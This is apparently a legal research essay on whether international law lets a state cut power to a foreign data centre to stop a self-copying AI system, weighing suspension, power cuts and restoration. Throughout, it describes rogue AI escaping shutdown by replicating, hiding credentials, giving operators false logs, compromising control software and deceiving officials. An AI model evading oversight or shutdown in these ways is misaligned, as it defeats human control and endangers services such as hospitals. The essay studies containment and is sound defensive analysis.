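The British government also set a deadline. If the salvage company had not floated the ship by Tuesday, the last day of the spring tides, more drastic action would follow. A can work out its own deadline by subtracting the time the power cut needs, plus a margin for error, from the time at which it expects the harm. Until then it has time for gentler measures, unless delay would make the power cut less useful, for instance because the system is copying itself elsewhere.

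### Asking the host state and the provider

The duty to ask has the firmest support of the three. In a message to Congress in December 1841, President John Tyler objected to states that invade a neighbour "without even a remonstrance" and without any pressing necessity. Ashburton did not dispute that Britain should have complained first, but replied that it had done so, "wholly" without effect. Several hundred men with twelve guns had gathered on Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the river, and fired at people on the opposite shore while an American militia regiment looked on.

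The *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (1969), adopted after the *Torrey Canyon* disaster, sets out a full procedure in Article III. A coastal state threatened by oil must consult the other affected states before it acts, particularly the ship's flag state. It must promptly notify any people and companies that it knows the measure may affect, and take their views into account. It may also consult independent experts from an international list. In cases of "extreme urgency" it may act without prior notice or consultation, or break off consultations already under way, but it must still report what it has done.

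The Convention covers only oil pollution on the high seas, so it does not bind A here. But its reasons for requiring consultation arguably apply more strongly to A, because a coastal state must consult even before acting on the high seas, where no state is sovereign, and A would be acting in B's territory. The coastal state also owes this duty to private parties, so by analogy A should warn the hospital group if it can, even if it has no time to reach the other customers.

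Article 52 of the articles on state responsibility lets a state take urgent countermeasures without first giving notice of them and offering to negotiate, but its wording does not exempt the state from calling on the other side to comply. The International Law Commission accepts that the different notifications may come at the same time, so A could put everything into one short message to B.

The Commission made the exception because a state that receives advance notice might move its assets out of reach, which would defeat the purpose of the countermeasure. An AI system that can read the provider's email might do something similar if A announced the power cut there. That would justify keeping the plan secret from the system, but probably not from B's government, which A can reach by other means.

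The *Case Concerning Rainbow Warrior Affair* (1990) suggests that a state should seek consent even in a medical emergency. After French agents sank a Greenpeace ship in New Zealand, France agreed in 1986 to keep two of them on the Pacific atoll of Hao unless New Zealand consented to their removal. In December 1987 it flew one, Major Mafart, to Paris for medical treatment before New Zealand had agreed. The arbitrators held that extreme urgency could excuse such a removal only if France had made a good-faith effort to obtain consent. They applied the rule on distress, which covers officials who act to save people in their care, and regarded the wider plea of necessity as controversial.

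None of these authorities deals with a cloud provider, but a request to the provider is lawful and easy to make. If A never makes one, it will find it very hard to show under Article 25 that the power cut was the only way. Webster's suggested warning was also meant for the private individuals on the ship. During the *Torrey Canyon* crisis, a navy minister talked with the owners of the ship and its cargo. According to Hansard's *Torrey Canyon*, a written answer to Parliament, neither owner disagreed that refloating had a reasonable chance.

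Together, the sources support three fairly modest duties. A must always consider gentler measures, however briefly. It must ask B and the provider unless there is no time or asking would defeat the purpose. It must let someone try a gentler measure if there is time for the trial and it would not add serious danger.

### A quick answer, silence and a refusal

Suppose A's engineers expect the system to disable A's emergency services at 6 pm. Cutting the power takes an hour, and A wants another hour as a margin for error. If A asks for help at noon, it can wait until 4 pm, when it must start the cut.

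**The provider answers in 20 minutes.** It says it can find and suspend the workloads by 2 pm. A has to wait because the offer is lawful and leaves enough time. If the attack continues after 2 pm, A still has two hours to try something else with the provider, such as blocking the system's addresses.

The result changes if the provider says the search will take until midnight. A has then made its request and has good reason to think suspension will come too late, so it need not wait for suspension to fail. A should still want the search to continue, because finding more workloads may let it restore the power sooner. If the emergency services were going to fail at 1 pm, A would have to cut the power at noon and could only send its request at the same moment. This is close to the situation Webster described, with "no moment for deliberation".

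**The provider stays silent.** Half an hour without an answer is not a refusal. In the *Rainbow Warrior* case, the arbitrators blamed neither government for failing to arrange a medical examination on Hao, partly because the problem arose on a weekend and the time difference between Paris and Wellington was half a day. A should try the provider's emergency line, B's government and State C, where the provider has its headquarters. A single email to customer service would hardly count as a good-faith effort.

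It is less clear how long A must wait for a reply. Tyler regarded American territory as secure from such raids until the United States should "voluntarily acknowledge inability to acquit themselves of their duties", though he had allowed an exception for extreme necessity. Ashburton asked how long a government under attack could reasonably wait for help it had no reason to expect. The letters do not settle the question, but Ashburton's approach is more workable in an emergency. At 4 pm, A may treat the provider's help as unavailable, but must still consider what it can do alone, including filtering traffic at its own border and suspending the 40 workloads by remote intrusion.

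At 1 pm, B's government refuses to order a suspension or to let A act. A has met its duty to ask, but it still needs to consider B's reasons. If B refuses because the provider is already halting the workloads, a gentler measure is already under way. If B thinks A has identified the wrong programs, A should recheck its evidence, since B may be able to see the provider's records.

If B gives no reason, A can stop counting on its cooperation. B's refusal may also breach its duty not to let its territory harm other states, which could allow A to take countermeasures. But the refusal doesn't make the power cut any gentler than suspending the 40 workloads without permission. B could not convincingly argue afterwards that A should have waited for a suspension that B had forbidden.

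### When the power has to come back

Ashburton accepted that necessity could suspend respect for another state's territory only "for the shortest possible period". Article V(2) of the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* similarly provides that measures "shall cease as soon as that end has been achieved". Article V(3) deals separately with proportionality.

The end set by Article I of the Convention is to prevent, mitigate or eliminate a "grave and imminent danger", which is a lower standard than removing every trace of oil. By the same logic, A would have to restore the power once the system no longer posed such a danger, even if some fragment of it survived. Article VI requires a state to compensate for damage from measures that go beyond what was reasonably necessary. Under a similar rule, A would owe compensation for the extra hours if it kept the data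 centre's power off after the danger had passed.

Under Article 27 of the articles on state responsibility, a state must again comply with its original obligation "if and to the extent" that its excuse no longer exists. The International Law Commission explains that these words cover situations where conditions ease gradually and the state can perform part of the obligation. In the invented case, if the system turns out to be confined to one hall, A can no longer rely on necessity to keep the power off in the other halls. The Commission also notes that states may need to settle practical arrangements for resuming performance. A would probably have to tell B exactly how it cut the power, so that the operator could restore it safely.

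Under Article 53, by contrast, A must end its countermeasures as soon as B has complied with its obligations to end its wrong and make reparation. B's duty is only to take reasonable steps against the system, so B may comply fully while a hidden copy keeps running. A would then have to end the countermeasures, although it might still have a plea of necessity if the remaining danger was grave enough. If instead the system is gone but B has not paid for the harm, Article 53 alone would not yet require A to stop. But continuing to cut off a hospital to make B pay would very likely be disproportionate and could breach human rights obligations.

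The *Rainbow Warrior* arbitrators held that France had to restore the original situation once the medical emergency was over, and that it should have returned Major Mafart to Hao by February 12, 1988, about two months after his evacuation. France relied on a doctor who wanted Mafart near a modern hospital in case a crisis required surgery. The arbitrators did not accept that a "remote and unlikely event" justified keeping him in France, particularly since any normally equipped surgical centre could have performed the operation.

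A could make the same kind of argument as the French doctor to justify keeping the power off in case the system reappeared. If the provider could now find and suspend the system within minutes, that possibility would be a poor reason to leave the hospital group without its computers.

A state cannot end a measure as soon as the danger passes unless it keeps checking whether the danger remains. Article 43(6) of the International Health Regulations expressly requires a state that has adopted its own extra health measures to review them within three months, taking into account the World Health Organization's advice and the criteria on scientific evidence. Three months would be far too long to wait before reviewing a measure against a data centre that serves a hospital. A sensible interval depends on how quickly the harm from the measure grows, so A might review a complete power cut every few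 hours and a block on a few addresses every week. No general rule sets these intervals, but a state that never reviewed its measure would struggle to prove that it had stopped in time.

### Proving that no copy remains

Gruetzemacher warns that regaining control of an AI system may be extremely costly or impossible. Showing that 40 workloads have stopped is much easier than showing that no copy of the system exists anywhere.

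Inside the data centre, engineers can compare the running programs with the provider's records and look for chips that are busy without a known customer. A large model needs specialised hardware, which narrows the search. But a copy that is not running uses no processor. It is a set of files, which the system may have encrypted, split up or stored in a customer's backups. Cutting the power does not erase those files, and engineers can't search the machines properly until the power is back.

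A search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a hidden copy but doesn't bring it to zero. Suppose A thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a copy is hidden in the building, and a 90 percent chance that a search would find it if it were there. After one clean search, the probability of a hidden copy falls to about 9 percent (0.05 divided by 0.55). A second clean search would reduce it to about 1 percent if the two searches were independent, but they often won't be, because engineers who use the same tools tend to miss the same files.

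Under the rules on when a measure must end, A can keep the power off only while the danger that justified doing so still exists. None of these rules requires proof that no copy remains, and if one did, A might never have to restore the power. A also has to connect the danger to B's data centre. A copy in another country may be very dangerous, but cutting power to B's data centre does nothing to stop it.

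A should have to show that the danger continues, since A is relying on an excuse. But B and the provider hold most of the evidence. If B refuses to let anyone inspect the machines, a court would probably be more patient with A's doubts. A joint inspection would be better for both sides. New Zealand sent its own doctor to examine Mafart in Paris, and the arbitrators relied heavily on the reports that followed. A and B could agree on independent engineers, perhaps from a list drawn up in advance, like the Convention's list of oil experts.

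### Restoring service in steps

The power should not simply come back on everywhere at once. Cloud control software often restarts programs that have stopped unexpectedly, so it might helpfully bring the 40 workloads back as well. Before anyone restores the power, the provider should be ready to disable automatic restarts, with the outside connections closed, and to cancel the system's accounts and access keys. In the invented case, the steps might then look like this:

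| Step | What comes back | What stays closed | What the engineers check before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooling, control software and the halls where nobody found the system | All outside connections; the servers that ran the 40 workloads | No unknown program starts |
| 2 | The hospital group, through a monitored link to its own clinics | Other outside traffic; the suspect servers | The traffic goes only to known addresses |
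| 3 | The other customers, in batches, with limits on very large outgoing transfers | The suspect servers | No attack comes from the building, and nobody tries to send out files large enough to hold the model |
| 4 | The suspect servers, after engineers have copied the disks as evidence and rebuilt the machines | The cancelled accounts and keys | The monitoring can end |

The hospital group comes before the other customers because its losses are the most serious. Its link is narrow at first, but doctors can read patient records again while the search continues. The second step might follow the first within an hour, but the fourth could take weeks, depending on what the engineers find.

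From the third step on, most customers have service again and the remaining restrictions are largely selective. A still needs a legal ground for any restriction it imposes in B without B's consent. B may well agree at this stage, since it also has an interest in keeping the system from restarting.

If the system reappears during the third step, A should normally return to the second step rather than cut all power again, because the engineers now know more about where the system hides and how to stop it. A would have to justify a second power cut separately, and could not rely on having done it before.

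## The argument that a self-copying system makes selective measures unreliable

A government that has cut the power to a whole data centre will probably defend itself by pointing out that this was no ordinary software. A faulty program stays where it is, but a migrating AI system can start again on other computers, so halting 40 workloads may achieve nothing. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI safety group Palisade Research, thinks the world is quickly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. As a legal defence for state A, the argument would go like this:

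1. The system can start a working copy on computers elsewhere.
2. A selective measure will miss some copies, or will alert the system so that it moves.
3. A broad measure would not fail in the same way.
4. So the selective measure is not effective.
5. So the law does not require A to use it.

Most of the public debate is about whether AI systems can copy themselves. A's defence depends at least as much on the claim about broad measures, which has the least support and becomes less plausible the better a system is at copying itself.

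### Whether a system can start a working copy elsewhere

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on the separate tasks that replication involves. The models were good at obtaining computing power from cloud companies but struggled to copy themselves onto it and to keep their access. Palisade later tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and found that AI models could break into computers, copy themselves and use the copies to attack more machines, as Euronews (2026) reported in May.

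Palisade had deliberately planted security flaws in the target computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look much less frightening in a company network with even moderate monitoring. His criticism of the copying result is fair, but it is less convincing about break-ins in general, because the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got past a real company's defences. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a more capable version of that swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*).

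Large models are also harder to move. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said that sending hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself yet, because it needs so many resources.

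The transfer may not take long, though. At one gigabit per second, a 500-gigabyte file takes a little over an hour to send, and at ten gigabits per second, less than seven minutes. Suspicious traffic therefore helps defenders only if they are watching and can block it at once. For a very large model, the bigger obstacle is probably finding enough specialised hardware at the other end.

Small models need much less hardware. In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of them by Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. It tested whether small models could run on cheap household electronics, install themselves there and spread from one device to the next without human help. The results were mixed:

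- A model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) ran across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly one word every three or four seconds, according to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*.
- A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware in the study.
- Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps, but they made mistakes when they had to do all of them in sequence.
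- GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole sequence and reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to do so, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.
- When small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

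Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Small self-copying systems may be possible soon after that. They would spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but would be hard to shut down because they would have no central point to switch off.

The tests were easier than real life. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) explains that Anthropic had removed some of the security steps. Saxton reports that the researchers call the results on spreading an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

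Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He complained that the researchers had explicitly told the programs to spread. That matters for predicting whether such a system will ever appear, but it does not help B, because in the invented case the system already exists and is attacking A. Kurtzer's other complaint, that the target machines required no login, is more relevant because it bears on whether this system could get into other computers.

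A would therefore need evidence about the system it faces. A model that needs racks of specialised chips can move to relatively few places, where a provider might notice it, while one that runs on television boxes could be almost anywhere. If the system in B needs racks of specialised chips, the Anthropic study does not show that it could escape.

### What a selective measure can miss

Workload suspension can miss copies. Colgan and colleagues, who set out the six-step ladder of responses, give a reason why each step might fail, and several of those reasons apply to suspension. The system may conceal its activity, it may hold credentials that no human knows about, and copies may already be running on computers that the developer doesn't control.

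In their main example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased machines. Over several weeks the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates more credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It also gives the firm false logs that show no problems. If the system in B had done the same, the provider might find 40 workloads and overlook another five.

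Suspension could also alert the system. Suppose it has copies with two other cloud providers, and A's officials approach the three companies one after another. When the first company suspends its share, the remaining copies lose contact with the suspended ones and may start spreading faster. It would be better for all three to search quietly, compare what they find, and suspend everything at the same time. This removes most of the warning, although it takes longer to arrange and one uncooperative provider can make it fail.

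Joint suspension also has a legal advantage, because A probably needs no excuse if the providers act themselves. If A cut the power to three data centres in three countries without permission, it would have to justify three breaches.

A selective measure can also succeed without finding every copy. Suppose the number of copies doubles every three days, within the range Zhou and Freeman expect for a small system, and investigators remove 90 percent of them once a week. The number grows about fivefold in a week, and removing 90 percent leaves about half as many copies as a week earlier, so the total keeps falling from week to week.

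In general, if *T* is the time between searches and *D* is the doubling time, the number of copies falls when each search removes a share larger than 1 − 2^(−*T*/*D*). In this example that share is about 80 percent. If the copies doubled every six hours, weekly searches could not realistically keep up, and daily ones would have to remove about 94 percent each time. The calculation assumes that the copies that escape one search are no harder to find than the others, which is optimistic for a system that can learn.

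### WannaCry and Emotet

Selective measures have a mixed record against older self-spreading software. In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in England. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web domain, and he registered it for about ten dollars. The worm turned out to contain an instruction to stop if it reached that domain, and the outbreak slowed sharply the same day.

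Hutchins didn't need to locate a single copy. Registering the domain was about as selective as a measure can be, and no state needed a legal excuse for it, because anyone may register an unused domain. It worked worldwide because all the copies depended on that domain.

A migrating AI system may have a similar dependency, such as a single control point or payment account. Zhou and Freeman mention that a self-copying system might download its weights again from a public site instead of carrying them, and the operator of that site could remove the file. A should look for such a weakness before concluding that it must find every copy.

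WannaCry is still a lucky case. Altered versions of the worm without the stop instruction appeared within days, and registering the domain did not decrypt anyone's files. A capable AI system might also rewrite itself if it stopped spreading, which the worm couldn't do.

Emotet supports A's argument better. It was a network of hijacked computers whose operators sold other criminals access to the machines. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries jointly took over its control servers, and in April they used them to remove the Emotet program from infected machines. By November Emotet was back, with help from another criminal network called TrickBot.

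The operation kept Emotet away for more than nine months, longer than anyone could have kept the power off in the affected data centres. A could cite Emotet's return as proof that selective measures do not last, but cutting the power would not have prevented that return either, because people rebuilt the network and could have done so from other buildings.

An AI system that nobody directs has no human operators to rebuild it, so it can come back only if a copy survives or someone releases it again. But there is also nobody to arrest, and Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that such a system "might be impossible to deter or threaten". Finding the copies is therefore more important, whichever measure A uses against them.

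### Whether a power cut avoids the same failures

A's defence works only if cutting the power would stop the system when suspending the workloads would not. If five copies are running in another country, neither measure in B would stop them.

Colgan and colleagues concede the point in a footnote. Their analysis covers systems that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They write that "pulling the plug is unlikely to work" if a system can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue a shutdown order.

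This creates a problem for A's whole argument. To dismiss suspension, A has to say that the system is good at copying itself, but such a system also escapes the power cut. If the system is bad at copying itself, the power cut may well work, but suspension may work too.

The reasons for failure that Colgan and colleagues list make this easier to see. The last column considers whether A would avoid each problem by cutting the power in B:

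| Step on the ladder | Why it might fail | Would a power cut avoid the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | The system conceals its activity, or no human watches closely enough | No, because A has to know which building to cut off |
| Voluntary disconnection; cancelling credentials | The system holds credentials that no human knows about | Only in that building; the credentials still work elsewhere |
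| Shutdown of the model | Copies already run on computers outside the developer's control | Only for copies in that building |
| Shutdown of the facility | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Partly, but the operator's generators may keep running |
| Compelled network disconnection | Many companies have to act, and one missed path is enough | Yes, once the machines actually stop |
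| Disconnection from the grid | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system uses computers abroad | This is the power cut |

Backup power kept data centres running in two recent events that Colgan and colleagues cite, and they call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop". The network links usually keep working while the generators run, so a system that noticed the switch to generators could use the remaining hours or days to copy itself out. A would then have warned the system without stopping it. Suspension does not have this weakness, because a workload that the provider has paused cannot react.

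The order may also come too late. Colgan and colleagues found that if US officials had to stop an AI system tomorrow, neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut its power quickly, even inside the United States. If the companies refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. A has no authority to order a utility in B to cut power, so it would have to rely on B's government or sabotage the supply.

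The system might also deceive or coerce the officials who would order a shutdown, compromise the computers that would carry out the order, or falsify the monitoring so that nobody sees a reason to act. Colgan and colleagues point out that several safeguards could fail together because a hostile system would try to make them fail. But these tactics would work against both an order to cut the power and an order to suspend workloads.

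Both measures also depend on finding the system. Barnett and colleagues consider the technology for monitoring and restricting data centres ready to use, but give the lowest rating to the equivalent tools for consumer computers. If the copies are on household devices, A has no building to cut off. It could black out a whole region, but many of the devices would start up again when the power returned.

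### Going broader still

A might answer that its measure was too small and that a system with copies everywhere requires action everywhere. Vermeer set aside local power cuts and examined three options that could reach the whole world.

One option was to shut down the internet, which would be very difficult. Stopping the exchange of routes between networks would require control of nearly all the companies that run the internet's backbone, many of which are outside the United States. Disabling the servers at the top of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might be easier, since nine of their twelve operators are headquartered in US territory. But stored copies of that directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI system might not need the names at all. Physically disconnecting the main exchange points would probably slow traffic without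 stopping it.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and coordinate that work without the internet.

Vermeer also considered a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Its effect on computers is very uncertain because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse. Covering the continental United States at high strength would take roughly 50 to 100 nuclear detonations.

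The remaining option was to release narrow AI tools that copy themselves. Some would compete with the rogue system for computing power, and others would remove it from infected machines. This is the only one of the three options that might selectively remove copies nobody has located. Vermeer regards it as speculative, and the tools could also get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that has already spread around the world. So A cannot defend its claim by proposing a broader measure. An internet shutdown would harm far more people than a power cut in B, and it would still leave copies on disks everywhere.

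### When the broad measure does better

A would have a much better case if it knew which building the system was in but not which workloads belonged to it. Suppose the attacks come from addresses that belong to the data centre, but the system has falsified the provider's records. Searching the machines of all 4,000 customers would take until midnight, but A's emergency services will fail at 6 pm. If the operator switches off everything, including the generators, nobody has to work out which programs belong to the system.

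Colgan and colleagues think a power shutdown would be most wanted in much the same situation, when a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware and no developer can shut it down. Vermeer also says authorities might cut the power to a group of data centres or a region if they can identify specific targets. But Vermeer is comparing a power cut with an electromagnetic pulse, so this does not show that a power cut is better than suspension.

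A broad measure may also work better if the system has taken over the provider's control software, because the engineers' screens could then show 40 machines as paused while they are still running. An operator who switches the building off by hand does not have to trust those screens. The same is true of an operator who unplugs the servers in a single hall, but someone has to know which hall to unplug.

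A's best argument is probably that a broad measure could gain time. If the system still exists only in B's data centre and is about to send out its weights, isolating the building for two hours could stop copies from spreading abroad. The system's ability to copy itself is then a reason to act broadly and early, and B could not easily argue that A should have waited for a careful search.

But this argument supports cutting the building's network links much more than cutting its power, because generators may keep the machines running. It may even support a narrower measure, limiting how much data each customer can send out, which the provider could do without knowing which customer is the AI system. At one gigabyte an hour, a 500-gigabyte file would take about three weeks to send. Doctors could still open patient records, though large scans and backups would be delayed.

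The limit would be much weaker if the 40 workloads used 40 separate accounts, because each could send part of the file and together they would send all of it in about 12 and a half hours. The limit also would not stop attacks that need little data, perhaps including the one on A's emergency services. In that situation A may need to cut every link to the building, at least until the engineers have narrowed the search.

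In these cases, A's reason for acting broadly is a fact about this building, such as false records or compromised control software. The general claim that AI systems can copy themselves would not be enough. A would also need some evidence that the system, or at least the part doing the damage, is still inside.

### From "not effective" to "not required"

Even if A proves that suspension would miss five copies, it still has to show that the power cut would stop them. If the copies are abroad, A cannot count them against suspension without also counting them against the power cut.

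If the five copies are in the same building, the power cut achieves more. A's case then depends on whether those five are enough to continue the attack or would be harmless for the hour a second search would take.

A also cannot conclude that a broad measure is lawful just because a selective one would be ineffective. Even if A had no duty to try suspension, it would still need a legal ground for cutting the power in B, most likely the plea of necessity. A power cut that leaves the attack running from other countries does not protect A's essential interest, so it can hardly be the "only way" to do so. The more evidence A produces that copies are running abroad, the harder it becomes to justify cutting off the 4,000 customers in B, unless A can also show that the copies in B are doing the serious damage.

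## How uncertainty about effectiveness changes the legal analysis

When State A has to decide, it usually won't know whether suspending the 40 workloads would stop the system. Its engineers might say that suspension will probably work, that a power cut is somewhat more likely to work, and that they could be wrong about both. International lawyers have written little about what a state may lawfully do when it has only advice like this.

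A may also be unsure about the danger itself, and the law treats that doubt more generously than doubt about the remedy. The two doubts can arise separately. A might be certain that an attack is coming but not know whether suspension would prevent it, or it might trust the provider's engineers completely but doubt that the system will attack.

### Doubts about the danger

The International Law Commission requires only that the evidence available at the time clearly establish the peril. This is more lenient than the International Court of Justice's test in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, under which a distant danger counts as imminent only if it is already certain and inevitable.

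Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, considers that standard unrealistic. James Crawford, who led the Commission's work on the final articles, explained after the judgment that a state pleading necessity acts before the danger materialises, so nobody can require it to prove that the danger would certainly have materialised otherwise. He thought the evidence could come from "a proper risk assessment procedure". The Commission's commentary omits that example and adds the word "clearly", which Manton suggests may not fit well with scientific uncertainty.

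Manton still thinks that Hungary failed to establish a likely peril. Much of its case was that nobody knew what the dams would do to the environment, which does not show that they were dangerous. So A could not plead necessity just because nobody knows what a migrating AI system might do. But if A had logs showing the system inside the computers that dispatch its ambulances, it would not also have to prove that the system would certainly have shut those computers down.

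The Commission's commentary also recognises that informed experts may disagree about whether a proposed measure is the only one available. But where the Commission accepts some uncertainty, it mentions only the peril. A could argue that the same tolerance should extend to the remedy, since the Commission raised both problems together. B could answer that the Commission saw both problems and relaxed the rule for only one. B's reading is closer to the text, although the Commission may not have considered whether to relax the rule for the remedy too.

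### The committee's example of 90 and 50 percent

In paragraph 371 of its decision, the ICSID committee that annulled the *Enron* award considered a state choosing between two measures. One is unlawful and has a 90 percent chance of being 90 percent effective. The other is lawful and has a 50 percent chance of being 60 percent effective. The committee asked whether the existence of the lawful measure defeats the state's plea if it takes the unlawful one, or whether the state may argue that its measure was the "only way" with a very high chance of being very effective.

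The committee left this open but said the original tribunal had to decide or assume an answer before applying Article 25. Neither party appears to have argued the point.

In the invented case, the unlawful measure could be the power cut, and the lawful one could be a filter at A's own border. The filter might have a 50 percent chance of protecting 60 percent of A's emergency services. If each measure protects nothing when it fails, the power cut protects 81 percent of the services on average and the filter 30 percent. But measures with the same average can have different outcomes. A filter certain to protect 30 percent of the services would leave A with a serious emergency whatever happens, while one with a 30 percent chance of protecting all of them might leave it with none.

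On the strictest view, a state cannot plead necessity if any lawful measure has some chance of helping. Singh accepts that a formal reading leads to this result but thinks it would make the doctrine nearly pointless. The plea exists so that states can deal effectively with a threat to an essential interest, which they could not do if they were confined to a poor measure. Singh therefore wants tribunals to compare how effective the measures are.

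This approach is sensible when the gap in effectiveness is as wide as in the committee's example, but it gives the state too much discretion when the gap is smaller. If suspension is 80 percent likely to work and a power cut 82 percent, the power cut is the only way to get an 82 percent chance. State A could then reject nearly any gentler measure by choosing its target probability after looking at the options.

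Manton rejects the comparison and proposes a minimum threshold. A measure counts as an alternative only if it would safeguard the essential interest. If suspension would do so, it counts even if the power cut would be more effective. Manton's reason is mainly that a tribunal of lawyers can hardly be expected, as a practical matter, to express the evidence as percentages when the economists in the Argentine cases did not.

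The threshold prevents A from insisting on the last two percentage points. But Manton does not quantify the threshold, so a tribunal would still have to return to the probabilities at a later stage and decide whether a 50 percent chance of protecting 60 percent of the emergency services is enough.

A tribunal could set the threshold by asking whether A would still have faced a grave peril, as Article 25 requires, after taking the gentler measure. A 50 percent chance that ambulances stop running is a grave peril, so the border filter would not be a real alternative. If the target were a tourism website, the same filter would be good enough. No direct authority supports this reading, but it keeps Manton's threshold and explains where that threshold lies.

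Arimatsu and Schmitt would require the less harmful measure only when the chances of success are roughly equal. Under their approach, A could probably choose the power cut in the committee's example, but not if the chances were 82 and 80 percent.

The committee compared an unlawful measure with a lawful one, whereas A may have to choose between two unlawful measures, such as breaking into the provider's software and cutting the power. Manton would generally ignore unlawful alternatives, but would require the state to take one that breaches the same obligation to a lesser extent. Both of A's options breach B's sovereignty, so A would have to choose the intrusion if it passes the threshold.

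The example also seems to assume that the state gets only one attempt. If A could try the filter at noon and still cut the power at 4 pm, the filter's low chance of success would matter much less.

### Likely effectiveness as part of proportionality

The *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* deals with the chance of success in a different place. Under Article V(3), anyone deciding whether a measure against an oil spill is proportionate must take account of:

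- the extent and probability of imminent damage if the state does nothing;
- "the likelihood of those measures being effective";
- the extent of the damage that the measures may cause.

The *Enron* committee was concerned with how effective the alternatives were, whereas Article V(3) concerns the effectiveness of the measure the state actually took. The difference matters when that measure is unlikely to work. Suppose nothing less harmful is available and the power cut has a 10 percent chance of stopping the system. The power cut could still be the "only way" in the sense that A has no other option. But under Article V(3), the low chance of success would count against it, and A would struggle to justify cutting off a hospital group.

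The Convention gives no weights or formula, but it shows that states have been willing to write probability into a rule about emergencies, which weakens Manton's practical objection. Complying with Article V(3) requires no calculation. A tribunal can find that a measure was "very unlikely" to work without deciding whether its chance of success was 5 or 10 percent.

A tribunal could also apply the three factors to workload suspension and compare the results. The article does not require this, but Article V(2) separately forbids measures that go beyond what is reasonably necessary or that unnecessarily interfere with the rights of other states, people and companies. It is hard to judge whether interference was unnecessary without considering the state's alternatives and how well they would have worked.

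### Hindsight, reasonableness and discretion

Suppose A cuts the power at 4 pm. Three months later, investigators discover that all 40 workloads depended on a single access key, and that the provider could have stopped the system in a minute by cancelling that key. Nobody knew this at the time. Whether A can still rely on its plea depends on a question that the ICSID committee raised in paragraph 372 but did not answer.

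The committee described three ways a tribunal could decide whether an alternative existed. The tribunal could use everything known at the date of its award. It could ask what a reasonable and suitably qualified decision-maker would have concluded from the information reasonably available when the state acted. Or it could allow the state a "margin of appreciation", meaning some room for its own judgment, and ask only whether the state could reasonably have thought that it had no alternative.

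In the access key case, A loses if the tribunal uses hindsight and probably wins under either of the other approaches. Hindsight can also help a careless state. Suppose A cuts the power without asking anyone about suspension, and investigators later find that suspension would have failed because the system had taken over the provider's control software. A tribunal using hindsight would treat the power cut as the only effective option, even though a reasonable decision-maker at the time would have at least telephoned the provider.

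Manton defends judging necessity in hindsight because the state that suffers from the measure is usually innocent and should not have to bear the consequences of another state's mistake. Manton also finds that tribunals have generally done so. *Necessity 20 Years On*, an article about how investment tribunals have applied Article 25, finds the same practice but criticises it as hindsight bias, and urges tribunals to judge from the position of the state when it acted. It adds that it is already virtually impossible for a state to prove that its measure was the "only way".

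Singh also opposes judging a state's choice in hindsight, because one can always identify options that nobody saw at the time, and a state facing an imminent danger is unlikely to think of all of them. Singh says that the *Enron* committee leaned towards this view as well. That is a generous reading, since the committee expressly declined to answer the question.

Manton's concern for the innocent state is valid, but compensation can meet much of it, and Article 27 leaves compensation open even when the plea succeeds. A tribunal could accept that A acted reasonably and still make it pay for the outage. Calling A a wrongdoer because of an access key nobody knew about would add little to B's protection. It would also be odd to judge the danger by the evidence available at the time, as the International Law Commission does, but judge A's response by evidence that turned up months later.

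Even in hindsight, it may be unclear whether another measure would have worked. If an attack stops when the power is cut, nobody will see whether suspension would have stopped it too. Wilson quotes the lawyer Matthew Parish's similar view that debates over what else Argentina could have done are "necessarily inconclusive", because they involve so many historical and political what-ifs. Wilson replies that tribunals must still rule, and predicts that future tribunals will treat speculation about other courses of action as suspect. That prediction goes further than the *Enron* decision, which objected to missing legal reasoning and did not forbid tribunals to consider what might have happened.

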